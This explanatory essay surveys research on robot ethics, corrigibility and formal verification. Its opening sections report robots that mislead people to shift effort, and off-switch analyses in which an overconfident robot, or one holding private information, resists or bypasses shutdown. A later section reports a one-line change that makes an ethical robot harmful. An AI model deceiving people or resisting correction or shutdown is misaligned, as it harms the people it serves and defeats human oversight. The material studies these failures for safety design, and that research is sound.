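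Suspicion protects the person only if she already knows something about the robot's effort cost. Losey and Sadigh also computed what happens when she realises that the robot may be trying to influence her. If she has good reason to expect a low effort cost, seeing the robot carry one plate does not convince her that the cost is high, and the robot carries all four. If she starts with very little idea of the cost, the robot still misleads her.

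In a simulation, a robot and a person pushed a table towards a goal. When the robot modelled the person as trusting, it began by pulling the table the wrong way, which convinced her that it did not care about the goal and that she should take over. The robot used more effort in total than it did with either of the two comparison strategies, but the table ended up closer to the goal, and the robot's combined penalty for effort and error was lower. The person's penalty also fell, so misleading someone does not always harm her. When the person did not learn from the robot's behaviour, the deception could backfire.

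They then ran a study in which ten volunteers aged 18 to 29 used a keyboard to balance a pendulum on a simulated cart with help from a virtual robot. Each person did five trials with a robot that always helped and five with a robot that began by unbalancing the pendulum to get the person more involved. The volunteers worked harder with the second robot, and the pendulum stayed upright for less of the time. On a seven-point scale, their agreement that the robot wanted to keep the pendulum upright was 5.60 for the first robot and 3.45 for the second, although both robots had that goal. But they felt they understood the two robots about equally well (5.45 and 5.05, a difference that was not statistically significant).

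The study was small and used a computer game. The researchers wrote the unbalancing strategy by hand, based on an idea from their model, so the study is evidence that people can be misled this way without noticing, but not that a maximising robot would find such a strategy by itself. The evidence for that comes from the worked example and the simulation.

Losey and Sadigh see a good use for the behaviour in stroke rehabilitation. Robots can help patients too much, and a patient who believes that the robot will not do all the work may exercise more. Whether that makes the robot untrustworthy depends on whether the patient shares the aim and would accept the method. The plate example is clearer, because the robot gains 0.4 by reducing the person's reward by 2. If its only objective were her reward, it would have brought all the plates. Its designers would then have to specify her reward, and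 they might get it wrong.

### Certainty about the wrong objective

A robot that is certain of its utility function has a reason to resist anyone who tries to switch it off, even if it has no instinct for self-preservation. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) quotes co-author Stuart Russell: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". If the utility function is wrong, a person may be right to switch the robot off, but the robot will still calculate that it should not let her.

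They propose building robots that do not assume they know what people want. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) summarises the approach in three principles: the robot's only objective is to satisfy human preferences, it starts out uncertain what those preferences are, and it learns about them from what people do. The mathematical version is called an assistance game, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), a human and a robot take turns acting to maximise a shared reward, which depends on a parameter $\theta$ that only the human knows. The robot keeps a probability for each possible value of $\theta$ and updates these probabilities when the human acts.

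The off-switch game is a simple example of this. A robot is considering an action but does not know its utility to the human, $U$. It can act immediately, switch itself off for a utility of 0, or announce the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off.

Suppose, to invent a case, that a care robot is about to throw out a pile of old newspapers. It gives a probability of 0.6 to the woman of the house being glad, which is worth 10, and 0.4 to her still wanting them, in which case throwing them out is worth −8. Acting at once is worth

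$$0.6 \times 10 + 0.4 \times (-8) = 2.8.$$

If the robot waits and the woman knows what she wants, she will let it continue when $U$ is 10 and stop it when $U$ is −8. Waiting is therefore worth

$$0.6 \times 10 + 0.4 \times 0 = 6.$$

The robot should wait. The difference of 3.2 is the expected loss that her veto prevents (0.4 × 8). Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that with a rational human, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, whatever the probabilities. This is because waiting is worth the average of $\max(U, 0)$, which can't be less than the average of $U$ or less than 0. They also prove that waiting is strictly better whenever the robot thinks $U$ could be either positive or negative. The robot leaves its off switch alone because the woman's decision to use it is information about what she wants.

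### When the human makes mistakes

The theorem assumes a human who never presses the switch by mistake. In the newspaper example, suppose the woman makes the wrong choice with probability $\varepsilon$, whichever choice is right. Waiting is then worth $6(1-\varepsilon) - 3.2\varepsilon = 6 - 9.2\varepsilon$, which is better than acting at once as long as $\varepsilon$ is below about 0.35. The robot should therefore defer even to someone who is wrong a third of the time. This threshold falls quickly as the robot becomes more confident.

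| Robot's probability that she will be glad | Value of acting | Value of waiting if she makes no mistakes | Error rate above which it acts without her |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 2.80 | 6.00 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 9.10 | 9.50 | 4% |
| 0.99 | 9.82 | 9.90 | 0.8% |
| 1.00 | 10.00 | 10.00 | 0% |

In the last row, any chance of a mistake makes the robot bypass the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also prove this case, showing that a robot that is certain about the human's preferences should wait only if the human is perfectly rational.

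A robot is sometimes right to override a person. The same researchers describe a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car is fairly certain what it should do and the toddler has very little idea, so it would be irresponsible to show the child a big red off switch. However, a care robot could apply the same reasoning to a woman with mild dementia, who makes more mistakes than most adults but still knows whether she wants her newspapers. The theorem doesn't specify how reliable the robot should assume she is, so the designers have to decide.

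Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that people make mistakes mainly when little is at stake. Benavoli and colleagues instead model people who cannot reliably tell apart two options of nearly equal value. They reproduce the earlier results and find that the robot will refrain from disabling its off switch only if it is uncertain about the human's utility.

### When the robot's model is wrong

The robot may be overconfident. Suppose the woman has a 0.6 chance of being glad, as before, but the robot's software puts it at 0.99, perhaps because most people in its training data were happy to lose their old newspapers. Suppose she also errs 2% of the time. The robot values acting at 9.82 and waiting at about 9.70, so it throws the newspapers out. The true values are 2.8 for acting and about 5.8 for waiting. The robot has maximised expected utility correctly according to its own probabilities,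 but it has acted without giving her the chance to correct it. *The Veto Variable* (2026) says more generally that the result needs calibrated uncertainty, meaning that events to which the robot assigns a probability of 0.6 happen about 60% of the time.

Designers cannot fix this by making the robot as uncertain as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had, and that extra uncertainty reduced that value more when the robot had more actions to choose from. Asking also interrupts the woman. If she loses 1 from each interruption, the robot should still wait at a probability of 0.6, because waiting gains 3.2. At 0.95 waiting gains only 0.4, so the robot should go ahead without asking.

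More evidence often corrects a bad starting estimate, but it can't raise the probability of a possibility that the robot has set to zero. If a designer lists ten things the woman might want and omits the right one, the robot may become more and more confident in a wrong answer. Its model of her behaviour can also be wrong. If the software treats her presses as accidents that happen half the time whatever she wants, waiting is worth only half of 2.8, and the robot has no reason to wait.

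Even accurate models may not be enough if the robot and the human know different things. *The Oversight Game* (2025) reports a result by Garber and colleagues that private information can lead a robot with the right objective to resist shutdown. For example, a robot that has smelled gas may expect a sensible person who hasn't smelled it to stop the robot from opening the windows in January. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note a related limitation of their model, in which the off switch is the robot's only source of information about what the human wants. If the robot had other sources, it might do best to disable the switch, find out more, and then decide for itself.

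A deeper objection is that there may be no utility function to learn. *The Specification Trap* (2025) argues that if some human values cannot be measured against one another, the "true" function the robot is trying to estimate does not exist. It also distinguishes being unsure which function a person has from being unsure whether she has one. Benavoli and colleagues extend their analysis to people who find some options incomparable, so the mathematics can accommodate part of this objection. They also point out that a person's choices reveal only how she ranks the options. The robot in the newspaper example needs to know how bad −8 is compared with how good 10 is, which a ranking does not show.

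A robot can also have reasons to accept correction other than uncertainty about what people want. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) gives the robot a small set of separate utilities and proves that they are enough to make it accept correction in a version of the off-switch game where neither the human nor the robot has full information. This is compatible with Benavoli and colleagues' finding that uncertainty is necessary, because their robot's only aim is to maximise the human's utility.

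All the results about deference through uncertainty assume that the robot is already trying to maximise a human's utility, which is hard to check in many current robots. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) raises this objection to the off-switch result and adds that building such a system is an open problem. In a planner, an inspector could look for the list of candidate utility functions, the probability of each and the model of human error, then recalculate the table above with the real figures. A vision-language-action model trained to imitate demonstrations has none of these as explicit components. It may leave its off switch alone in every trial, but the theorem gives no reason to expect that it will continue to do so.

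## How can a robot be designed so that its decisions can be checked?

A decision is easier to check if one identifiable part of the robot makes it, and if an inspector can read what information that part had, which options it compared and why it chose one of them. *A Self-Negotiation Framework for Ethical Decision-Making during Task Interruptions in Service Robots* (2026) describes a robot with this kind of structure. One software module stores people's ethical profiles, another negotiates between competing demands, and another manages the robot's goals, so an inspector who objects to a decision knows where to look. (To protect privacy, the robot keeps a user's data only while it negotiates, which may leave her less to look at afterwards.)

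The deciding component can contain rules, a simulator or a store of past cases. Its contents affect how much an inspector can verify later.

### Forbidding an action

Baum and colleagues argue that utilities alone are not enough, using the example of their hospital robot, which either answers patients' requests or recharges. Suppose the robot is with a patient who needs resuscitating. It has enough charge to do this, but not to then return to the charging station. Other patients will probably need resuscitating later that night.

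To put invented numbers on the case, let $L$ be the utility of saving a life and $B$ the cost of a flat battery. If the robot leaves now to recharge, this patient dies, but it can expect to save 1.5 lives later. Then

$$EU(\text{stay}) = L - B, \qquad EU(\text{charge}) = 1.5L.$$

Charging is better no matter how highly the designers value a life, because raising $L$ increases the value of charging more than it increases the value of staying.

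Baum and colleagues think the robot should stay, and say that at least some ethicists would agree. For those who disagree, they argue that people would not trust a robot they saw turn away from a dying patient and head for its charger. They don't test this prediction, and in the example above staying saves half a life fewer on average. Loss of trust is also a consequence, which designers could in principle include in the utilities. Baum and colleagues accept that utilities might be enough for a full moral agent if only consequences mattered morally, since such an agent would take the effects on trust into account. But they don't think robots are such agents, or that most people think about morality this way. People want to know in advance that certain actions are forbidden.

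Designers who use utilities can also penalise the robot for leaving the patient. If the penalty is $D$, charging has a utility of $1.5L - D$, and the robot stays as long as $D$ is more than $0.5L + B$. Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015) acknowledge in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* that suitable weights can reproduce a veto of this kind in their own system.

However, the penalty is harder to check than a rule. On a night when the robot expects to save three lives later, $D$ has to be more than $2L + B$, so a penalty that worked on an ordinary night may fail. As with the penalty for breaking trust in the investment game, an inspector has to check that this one is large enough for the worst case the robot could face, and check again whenever someone changes another utility. If the software instead contains a rule against leaving a patient who needs resuscitating, she can read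 the rule and see that it makes no exception for busy nights.

Baum and colleagues propose using such rules to filter out forbidden options before the robot compares expected utilities. The robot then picks the remaining option with the highest expected utility, choosing at random if there is a tie. Their hospital robot must answer a high-priority request. It must recharge if the request is low-priority and the battery would not last for the task and the journey back. Otherwise it may do either, and it chooses by expected utility.

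This requires the robot to know the priority of each request. In the example it does not, because patients who could state a priority might always claim to have an emergency. The robot has only probabilities, so Baum and colleagues replace the simple filter with a method that weighs each rule by its importance and the probability that it applies. Suppose the battery is low and a call has a 5% chance of being an emergency and a 95% chance of being trivial. If the robot multiplies importance by probability, it answers only if the emergency rule is more than 19 times as important as the recharging rule. So the designers have to choose a weight after all. They could give the emergency rule infinite weight, but then the robot would answer every call that might be an emergency until its battery ran out.

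The inspector can still work through the arguments the robot stores for each decision and see whether she gets the same result. But there may be a lot of arguments to check. If three patients are calling and each might want any of five things, there are 125 possible situations, and the robot needs a separate argument for every rule that applies in each one.

### Simulating each action first

Designers can also have the robot predict the result of each available action and rule out the actions that would be worse for people. Winfield, Blum and Liu built such a component, called a consequence engine, in *Towards an Ethical Robot* (2014). It runs alongside the robot's ordinary controller, which can work without it.

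In one example, a person is walking towards a hole in the ground and a robot is nearby. The engine starts from their current positions and simulates what would happen to both for each action the robot could take. For each action, it gives the person and the robot separate danger scores, which are 0 for safe, 4 for a low-speed collision and 10 for falling into the hole. If the person is equally safe whatever the robot does, the engine keeps the actions that are safe for the robot. Otherwise, it keeps the actions with the lowest score for the person, even if they endanger the robot.

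Dennis and colleagues rebuilt the engine with an explicit order of priority. Their version first keeps the actions with the lowest score for people, and from those it keeps the actions with the lowest score for the robot. The robot then takes whichever remaining action brings it closest to its goal. The table shows how these rules work for three actions in two situations. The scores for a person in danger come from Winfield and colleagues, and the other figures are invented.

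| Action | Scores if she is walking towards the hole (person, robot) | Scores if she is standing clear (person, robot) | Distance left to the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight ahead | 10, 10 | 0, 10 | 1.0 m |
| Ahead left | 10, 0 | 0, 0 | 1.2 m |
| Ahead right | 4, 4 | 0, 0 | 1.8 m |

If she is walking towards the hole, only "ahead right" has a score below 10 for her. The robot therefore bumps into her before she can fall, although this is the longest way to its goal and the collision could damage the robot. If she is standing clear, all three actions are safe for her. "Straight ahead" would put the robot in the hole, so the engine removes that option, and the robot goes left because that leaves it closer to the goal.

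An inspector can read the order of priority in a few lines and judge whether it is right. Under this order, for example, the robot would deliberately go into the hole to save a person from a slow collision, because any difference in the person's score outranks every difference in the robot's. Dennis and colleagues recognise that this is too rigid, and that a robot may sometimes be justified in coming a little too close to someone to prevent its own destruction. Their engine also treats an outcome as equally bad in all circumstances.

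A weighted sum is more flexible. Suppose the engine adds the person's score to the robot's and chooses the action with the lowest total. The collision scores 4 + 4 = 8 and the robot's fall scores 0 + 10 = 10, so the robot bumps into the person. If the engine first multiplies the person's score by anything above 1.5, the robot falls instead. Designers can use the weights to allow exceptions, but the inspector has to do arithmetic to find out what they are.

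The explicit priorities are simple enough that Dennis and colleagues could prove things about them. The simulator's accuracy needs separate evidence, because an engine with perfect priorities will still make bad choices if its predictions are wrong. The engine also looks only one action ahead, so it may choose an action that seems harmless but leaves the robot with only harmful options.

### The trials with small robots

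Winfield and colleagues tested their engine on e-pucks, which are small wheeled robots. One e-puck had the engine, while others stood in for people. The stand-ins drove straight ahead and could not detect the hole, which existed only in software. They did turn away from obstacles, so the robot with the engine could rescue one by getting in its way. Overhead cameras tracked the robots' positions, and twice a second a laptop simulated the next ten seconds for each of about 30 possible actions.

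On its own, the robot always avoided the hole. When one "human" was heading for the hole, the robot intercepted it in every run and then continued to its own goal. In 33 further runs, the researchers sent two "humans" towards the hole at once, from equal distances. The robot rescued at least one in about 58% of these runs and both in 9%.

In one of the runs where the robot rescued neither "human", the engine did not favour either of them, so the robot tried to reach both and got to neither in time. It did better in other runs partly because of noise. The "humans" did not start at exactly the same time or place, so the engine sometimes detected danger to one of them first and the robot went straight to that one. A person who had to choose would probably pick somebody and keep going. The robot chose its action afresh at every update, and nothing in its priorities required it to continue a rescue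 it had begun. An inspector could approve those priorities for every decision and still miss this problem, because it arises from a series of decisions.

The trials support only a limited claim about ethical behaviour. Winfield (2014), in *On internal models part 2 ethical robot*, wrote that the team was not claiming to have built a robot that an ethicist would accept as ethical, although he thought that even a "minimally ethical" one could be useful. The e-puck used weighted scores instead of the if-then rule, with the weights set so that danger to a "human" outweighed progress towards the goal. The researchers had programmed the robot's model of the arena in advance, so the robot could not have coped with a second hole.

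Vanderelst and Winfield (2017) knew of only one effort besides their own that had given real robots moral principles. *A Real-Time Neuro-Symbolic Ethical Governor for Safe Decision Control* (2026) has since applied the idea to robot arms.

### Changing one line

A robot that can predict what will help a person can also predict what will harm her. *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* (Vanderelst and Winfield, 2016) demonstrated this with two Nao humanoid robots. One stood in for a person choosing between two buttons. The right button earned a reward and the wrong one a penalty. The other robot, her assistant, knew which button was right. It could do nothing, go to either button itself, or point to either button, and it assumed that she would follow its advice.

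For each of these five actions, the robot assistant's software predicted where the human and the robot would end up. It then scored how good the result was for the human ($q_h$) and for the robot ($q_r$). In the ethical version, the robot chose the action with the highest $q_h$. The researchers then changed the one line of code that sets which score to maximise.

| Version | Score it maximises | If the human heads for the right button | If the human heads for the wrong button |
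|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical | $q_h$ | Does nothing | Points to the right button |
| Competitive | $q_r$ | Goes to the right button itself | Goes to the right button itself |
| Aggressive | $-q_h$ | Points to the wrong button | Does nothing |

All three versions used the same predictions, so showing that a robot predicts people's behaviour accurately does not show that it will use those predictions to help them. A single test might not identify the aggressive robot either. It does nothing when the human is already making a mistake, so an observer might conclude that it is slow or faulty. The tester also has to see what the robot does when the human is right.

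An identifiable component lets an inspector who can read the code find the changed line very quickly. But somebody could change the line after she leaves, so her approval is useful only if the robot in the house runs the same software she read. Vanderelst and Winfield consider making robots confirm their ethical rules with a secure server and disabling any that fail. They think this is feasible but unlikely to stop a determined designer or hacker, and they conclude that preventing misuse requires legislation.

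They call this an inherent limitation of ethical robots, but it applies to any robot that can predict people well enough to help them, even one without a separate ethics component. Someone could retrain a learned policy to be harmful, and the change might be much harder to find in a network than a minus sign is in a program.

### Rules with exceptions

Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot* explains that basing a robot's ethics on consequences suits engineers because a simulation can estimate them, and that it is much harder to see how to build a robot whose ethics rest on duties or virtues. Researchers have nevertheless turned duties into a practical design. In *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026) wrote nine rules for a humanoid robot that helps patients with diabetes exercise and keep to a diet. They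 revised the rules with advice from outside experts, put them in a component separate from the rest of the robot's software, and tested that component in simulation and on a real robot.

Each rule has a default and may have exceptions, and later exceptions override earlier ones. One of the rules for exercise sessions goes roughly like this:

1. If the patient is not exercising, show the next exercise after one minute.
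2. Unless she did fewer repetitions than expected, in which case encourage her.
3. Unless the robot has already encouraged her, in which case ask on its screen how she is and what she would like.
4. Unless the exercises have caused her physical problems, in which case suspend the session and alert a nurse.

A physiotherapist with no knowledge of programming could read the robot's nine rules and see how it would respond to a patient who stops early because her knee hurts. It would first urge her to continue. De Sanctis and colleagues explain that the robot considers physical problems only after encouraging the patient, so that it does not interrupt sessions unnecessarily. They say that the robot's ordinary software should deal with severe problems, so checking the nine rules does not cover those. The physiotherapist might accept this arrangement or want the exceptions in a different order,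 but she can raise any objections before the robot is used with patients.

A rule can also treat a small shortfall the same as a large one. Nine repetitions out of ten count as "fewer than expected", just as two do. *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (2026) rewrites rules for a healthcare robot in fuzzy logic, where a condition can be partly true, and applies this to situations in which rules conflict. A robot could then respond more gently to a small shortfall than to a large one. However, the inspector has to check both the rules and how the software turns each observation into a degree of truth.

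### Learning from cases

Kuipers doubts that anyone can write enough exceptions. He compares the boundary between right and wrong actions to a fractal, a shape that shows more detail however closely one looks. A simple rule can approximate such a boundary but never match it exactly. People refine their judgment through experience, and he proposes that robots do the same by storing cases of the form

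$$\langle S, A, S', v \rangle,$$

where $S$ is a situation, $A$ the action somebody took in it, $S'$ the resulting situation and $v$ an evaluation of how good or bad this was. When the robot has to act quickly, it looks for stored cases that resemble its current situation. It adapts the actions that turned out well and avoids those that turned out badly.

In one of his examples, two people are in conflict. The robot has one stored case in which a fight ends in a killing, evaluated as "bad", and another in which an argument ends in an agreement, evaluated as "good". The robot should try to make the situation more like the second case. Cases can be very detailed, like a memory, or as sparse as a story. If a case leaves out almost everything, it becomes a rule, such as "do not kill". A sparse case matches more situations but is worse at distinguishing those that call for different actions.

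The robot updates its store of cases more slowly than it acts. After an action, when there is time, it evaluates the result, perhaps by calculating utilities, and adds a new case. Over a longer period, it can turn groups of similar cases into general rules. It can also learn from near misses. A self-driving car that has just avoided hitting a child might trace the danger back to a ball rolling out between parked cars, and slow down the next time it sees one.

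An inspector can read the robot's stored cases, but the cases alone don't determine what it will do. Suppose a care robot has two cases. In one, it woke a woman who was asleep in her armchair and she was upset, a bad outcome. In the other, it called an ambulance when she was lying on the floor with her eyes closed, a good outcome. Now it finds her lying on a yoga mat with her eyes closed. It will call an ambulance if its measure of similarity depends mainly on where she is lying, but leave her alone if the measure depends mainly on whether she is breathing calmly. The inspector therefore also has to examine the measure of similarity, which may itself come from a trained network.

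Suppose a robot chooses what to do by finding the stored case most similar to its current situation. It calls an ambulance for a woman lying on a mat, she is annoyed, and it stores the call as a mistake. If she collapses on the same mat a month later, the robot may match the situation to that case and do nothing. A check of the original cases would not have covered this, so someone has to decide when the cases have changed enough to need another check. If the stored cases and the measure of similarity stay fixed, engineers can at least replay situations and see what the robot would choose.

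Kuipers thinks it may be possible to copy what one robot has learned to sufficiently similar robots. He points out that when self-driving cars share a store of cases, the behaviour of one is evidence about all of them. This would reduce the testing needed, but one bad case would also affect every robot that received it. He presents the whole design as a sketch with open problems, including whether the situations before and after an action are enough to describe what was morally important about it.

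### Rules or experience?

Scheutz and Arnold (2016), in *Feats without Heroes*, argue for keeping the reasoning explicit. They think it is a mistake to ask what virtues a robot should have, and that designers should ask what the best action is and how the robot can reach it accountably. For this they want "a computationally explicit, trackable means of decision-making". They write a norm as

$$C \rightarrow \{\neg\}\{O, P\}\{\alpha, \sigma\},$$

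which means that in context $C$, an action $\alpha$ or a state of affairs $\sigma$ is obligatory ($O$) or permitted ($P$), or is not ($\neg$).

Scheutz and Arnold give the example of a robot looking after a resident who is in agony and wants a painkiller a few hours early. The doctor has told the robot that this would do no harm but has not authorised it, and she will be away for two hours. The robot has an obligation about a state, to keep the resident out of extreme distress, and an obligation about an action, to give no drugs without consent. If both are written down, an inspector can see the conflict in advance and ask which norm takes priority. Scheutz and Arnold leave that question to others, since their notation does not determine which norms to include or how to rank them.

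By contrast, Kuipers cites the 2009 book *Moral Machines* by Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen. By his account, they conclude that designs based on rules or on maximising utility are either too simple to match people's moral intuitions or too complicated for a robot to compute. They prefer that designers name the important virtues and let the robot learn the details from experience. Kuipers agrees, and says that Scheutz and Arnold underestimate how complex real situations are. For example, a rule of war that protects non-combatants is easy to write, but it is very hard to specify how a robot should recognise a non-combatant from its camera images.

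This is a good objection, but it also applies to Kuipers's own design. A store of cases needs descriptions such as "fighting" and "arguing", and he suggests that a neural network might supply them. In either design, the inspector can check what the robot does once its software has classified the resident as being in distress. The inspector needs separate evidence that the software classifies her correctly, because even a good rule or case won't help her if her silence is misclassified as calm.

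The two sides also disagree less than they first appear to. Kuipers wants robots to be able to explain their decisions, and expects that both rules and cases could support this. Scheutz and Arnold accept that a robot may need a lot of machine learning to pick up the expectations of the people around it. The later *Extended Norms* (Arnold and Scheutz, 2022) raises the possibility that neither learned preferences nor explicit norms are enough when people and robots actually interact.

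For someone who has to approve a robot, the practical difference is that a person adds exceptions to written rules and can check them first, while a robot that learns from cases can add its own unsupervised. Developers could keep much of the benefit of learning by letting a robot collect cases but not act on them until people have reviewed them. The robot would then improve more slowly and might repeat a mistake during the review.

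Researchers are also trying to combine explicit reasons with learned behaviour in one machine. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) adds an ethics module to a robot's learned policy. The module infers obligations from stated reasons, and the design is meant to make the robot meet them. An inspector could read the reasons but would still need evidence that the policy follows the module. According to *A Real-Time Neuro-Symbolic Ethical Governor for Safe Decision Control*, existing research lacks systems that combine learned perception with readable rules and run fast enough to control a robot. When the whole policy is a neural network, developers can sometimes split it into two modules and inspect what passes between them.

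## What can be proved about a decision-making program?

An inspector who reads a robot's rules one at a time can miss a problem that only appears over a series of decisions. The e-puck that dithered between two "humans" and saved neither followed sensible priorities at every step. Engineers look for such problems with model checking, in which a program works through every possible sequence of events for the robot's software, or for a model of it, and compares each one with a specification.

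### Searching every run

Suppose a care robot looks after a woman who may or may not call it at each step. If she calls, the robot answers, which uses half of a full charge. If she doesn't, it recharges fully.

A state is a complete description of everything the model keeps track of. Here that is the battery level (full, half or flat) and whether she is calling, which gives six states. A run is a sequence of states that the rules allow. Requirements about whole runs need a language for time, so engineers write them in temporal logic, where $\Box$ means "always" and $\Diamond$ means "eventually". Two sensible requirements for this robot are

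$$\Box\,\neg\text{flat} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \Box(\text{call} \rightarrow \Diamond\,\text{answered}).$$

The specification requires that the robot's battery is never flat and that, whenever its user calls, the robot eventually answers. It needs both requirements because a robot that never left its charger would keep its battery full but leave the user's calls unanswered.

*Model Checking AORTA* (2015) describes how one model checker searches. It follows a single path to the end, then backtracks to a point where something else could have happened and follows that instead. The care robot has infinitely many possible runs, which can continue forever, but they pass through only six states, so a finite search can cover them all. When the checker returns to a state it has already explored, it can stop following that path because nothing new can follow.

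The care robot fails the battery requirement, and the checker reports a run that breaks it, which engineers call a counterexample:

1. The battery is full and she is not calling.
2. She calls while the battery is full.
3. The robot answers, which leaves half a charge, and she calls again.
4. The robot answers, and the battery is flat.

Suppose an engineer changes the rule so that the robot answers a call only with a full battery, and otherwise recharges while the caller waits. The checker now finds only four states that the robot can reach. The battery is not flat in any of them, and the caller never waits for more than one step of charging, so both requirements hold in every run of the model. A thousand tests would have missed the original fault if none of them included two calls in a row.

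Many model checkers examine a separate model that an engineer has written, so a mistake in the model can make the result wrong. *Safe-ROS* (2025) explains that Java PathFinder avoids this by exploring all the possible behaviours of the actual Java program. Agent Java PathFinder, or AJPF, extends it to programs that store beliefs and goals explicitly. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) notes that AJPF checks the code the agent will run, and does so before the robot operates, so the check does not slow the robot down.

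Another method is theorem proving, in which an engineer describes the system in logic and deduces the requirement from that description, usually with help from software. Luckcuck (2020), in *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems*, notes that this works even for systems with infinitely many states. In one of his examples, researchers proved that a wheeled rover would not collide with fixed or moving obstacles, and their software completed 85% of the steps automatically. But he considers the method harder to learn than model checking, and its results harder to explain to people without a mathematical background.

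### Checking the agent, whatever the world does

A real household has far too many states to list. In the early 2010s, Fisher, Dennis and Webster proposed in *Verifying Autonomous Systems* that the model initially leave out the world. Their method is for robots in which a rational agent makes the high-level choices and ordinary control software carries them out. Such an agent rarely uses exact sensor values. It might instead receive a low-battery alert, which is either present or absent. A checker can therefore search all the agent's decisions, even though the robot's arm can be in infinitely many positions.

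The method has four steps:

1. Engineers isolate the agent and describe the inputs it can receive and the outputs it can send.
2. The checker runs the agent in an environment that can supply any combination of those inputs, and looks for a run that breaks the requirement.
3. Engineers add assumptions about the world and the rest of the robot, then deduce what follows for the whole system.
4. If the agent changes, they go back to the first step. If they learn more about the world, they only revise the assumptions.

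Fisher and colleagues give the example of a robot searching for survivors after an earthquake. They proved

$$\Box\big(B\,\text{can leave} \rightarrow (B\,\text{found} \lor B\,\text{area empty})\big),$$

where $B$ means "the robot believes". If the robot believes it can leave, it also believes either that it has found someone or that the area is empty. At every location, the checker explored what would happen if the sensors reported a survivor and what would happen if they did not.

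This robot could still walk away from someone buried under rubble. To rule that out, the engineers have to assume that its sensors detect people accurately and that its motors work. Then either the robot will find a person or the area is empty. The proof about the agent doesn't depend on these assumptions, so engineers can fit a better sensor without repeating the proof, unless the agent's inputs change.

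The same researchers wanted to prove that a satellite would stay on its path, but a leak from a broken fuel line could push it off. They proved instead that if the satellite believes it is off its path, it will eventually form an intention to return. Some attempted proofs failed and revealed bugs. In one, a message telling the satellite to go somewhere else could arrive while it was correcting its course, and it would then try to go to two places at once. When the researchers allowed for thruster faults that the satellite could not repair, they could prove only that it would eventually either believe it was permanently on its path or have told ground control about the problem.

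### Why the requirements are about beliefs

Traditional verification aims to show that bad things never happen. Fisher and colleagues aim to show that the agent never chooses something it believes will turn out badly:

$$B(\varphi \rightarrow \Diamond\,\text{bad}) \rightarrow \Box\,\neg I\,\varphi.$$

$I$ means "the agent intends". If the agent believes that achieving $\varphi$ will eventually lead to something bad, it never intends to achieve $\varphi$.

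Part of their reason is practical. Nobody can model the world exactly, so nobody can prove what an action will really do. They also want to judge the agent roughly as people judge each other. We usually think someone has behaved safely if she took account of what she knew and competently chose the safest option she could see.

Suppose a care robot gives a woman her evening tablets twice. Its software may have recorded the first dose but followed rules that allowed another, or the pillbox sensor may have failed, leaving the software with no record of the first dose. The danger to her is the same, but the first fault calls for different rules and the second for a better sensor. Engineers can rule out the first fault before deployment by proving that the software never gives a dose after recording that she has had it, as long as the robot runs the code they checked.

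### The robot, the hole and two people

Dennis and colleagues used AJPF to check their version of the consequence engine, which simulates each action and removes the ones that are worse for people. They had to rewrite the engine in Java. They also replaced the e-pucks' arena with a 5×5 grid, because the search needs a finite number of states.

The hole is in the central square. The robot and two people start in a column along one side. At each step, the robot can move in a straight line to any square, and each person has a 50% chance of moving towards the hole. The robot cannot reach its goal in one move. Of the moves the engine allows, the robot makes the one that takes it closest to its goal. The checker explores what happens both when a person moves and when she stays still.

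The researchers proved that the robot always reaches its goal. They could not prove that nobody falls into the hole, because in this model someone can. In their counterexample, the second person will fall at her next step, and the robot is on the far side of the hole. No set of priorities could save her at that point, because any straight line from the robot to her crosses the hole, and the robot would fall in before it reached her.

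They then looked for a weaker requirement that the robot could meet. They changed the simulated environment so that it told the robot when a person was in danger and when there was a safe path to that person. This information did not affect the robot's choices, but the checker could refer to it. For the first person, $h_1$, they proved

$$\Box\big((B\,\text{danger}(h_1) \land B\,\text{path to}(h_1)) \rightarrow \Box\,\neg B\,\text{in hole}(h_1)\big).$$

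In words, if the robot believes that this person is in danger and that it has a safe path to her, it will never later believe that she has fallen in. They proved the same for the second person.

Both proofs succeeded because the robot never had to choose between two people in danger. If it could have reached either one, it would have had to leave the other at risk. Dennis and colleagues explain that the robot could not tell that anyone was in danger until somebody had moved, and its own first move always took it to the same far corner. Whenever both people were then in danger, the hole was between the robot and the second person. The robot had no safe path to her, so the requirement did not apply. The proofs are correct, but they don't show how the robot would choose between two people it could reach.

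They also checked the engine without the grid. They gave it four abstract actions, each of which might lead to any combination of four outcomes, in which a person falls into the hole, the robot falls in, a person is in a collision, or the robot is in a collision. That makes 16 combinations for each action and 65,536 for all four, and the checker went through them all. In every case, if the engine selected an action that it predicted would put a person in the hole, it predicted the same for the other three actions. This result is more general than those for the grid because it does not depend on where anyone is standing.

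### From yes or no to a probability

A proof that someone could fall in doesn't show whether that would be a freak accident or something that happens most days. Requirements about what a robot believes can also be too strict. Like worst-case reasoning, they would keep the care robot waiting at the doorway. Fisher and colleagues suggest that future work could verify that an agent never chooses an option it believes is more likely to end badly than the alternatives. But this would still make the robot wait, because waiting carries no risk of a collision. The researchers also want the requirements to account for how serious each bad outcome is, which would allow a very small risk for a worthwhile benefit.

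Probabilistic model checking deals with part of this problem. The engineer gives each transition between states a probability, and the checker calculates how likely a requirement is to hold. *A Corroborative Approach to Verification and Validation of Human–Robot Teams* (2016) describes PRISM, a widely used tool that can report a probability instead of a yes or no answer.

The calculation for the care robot with the two-errand battery can be done by hand. Under the original rule, the battery goes flat if she calls at two successive steps. The chance of this within ten steps is about 8% if she calls with probability 0.1 at each step, and about 2% if that probability is 0.05. Halving the rate of calls cuts the risk to roughly a quarter, so the result depends heavily on the estimate of how often she calls.

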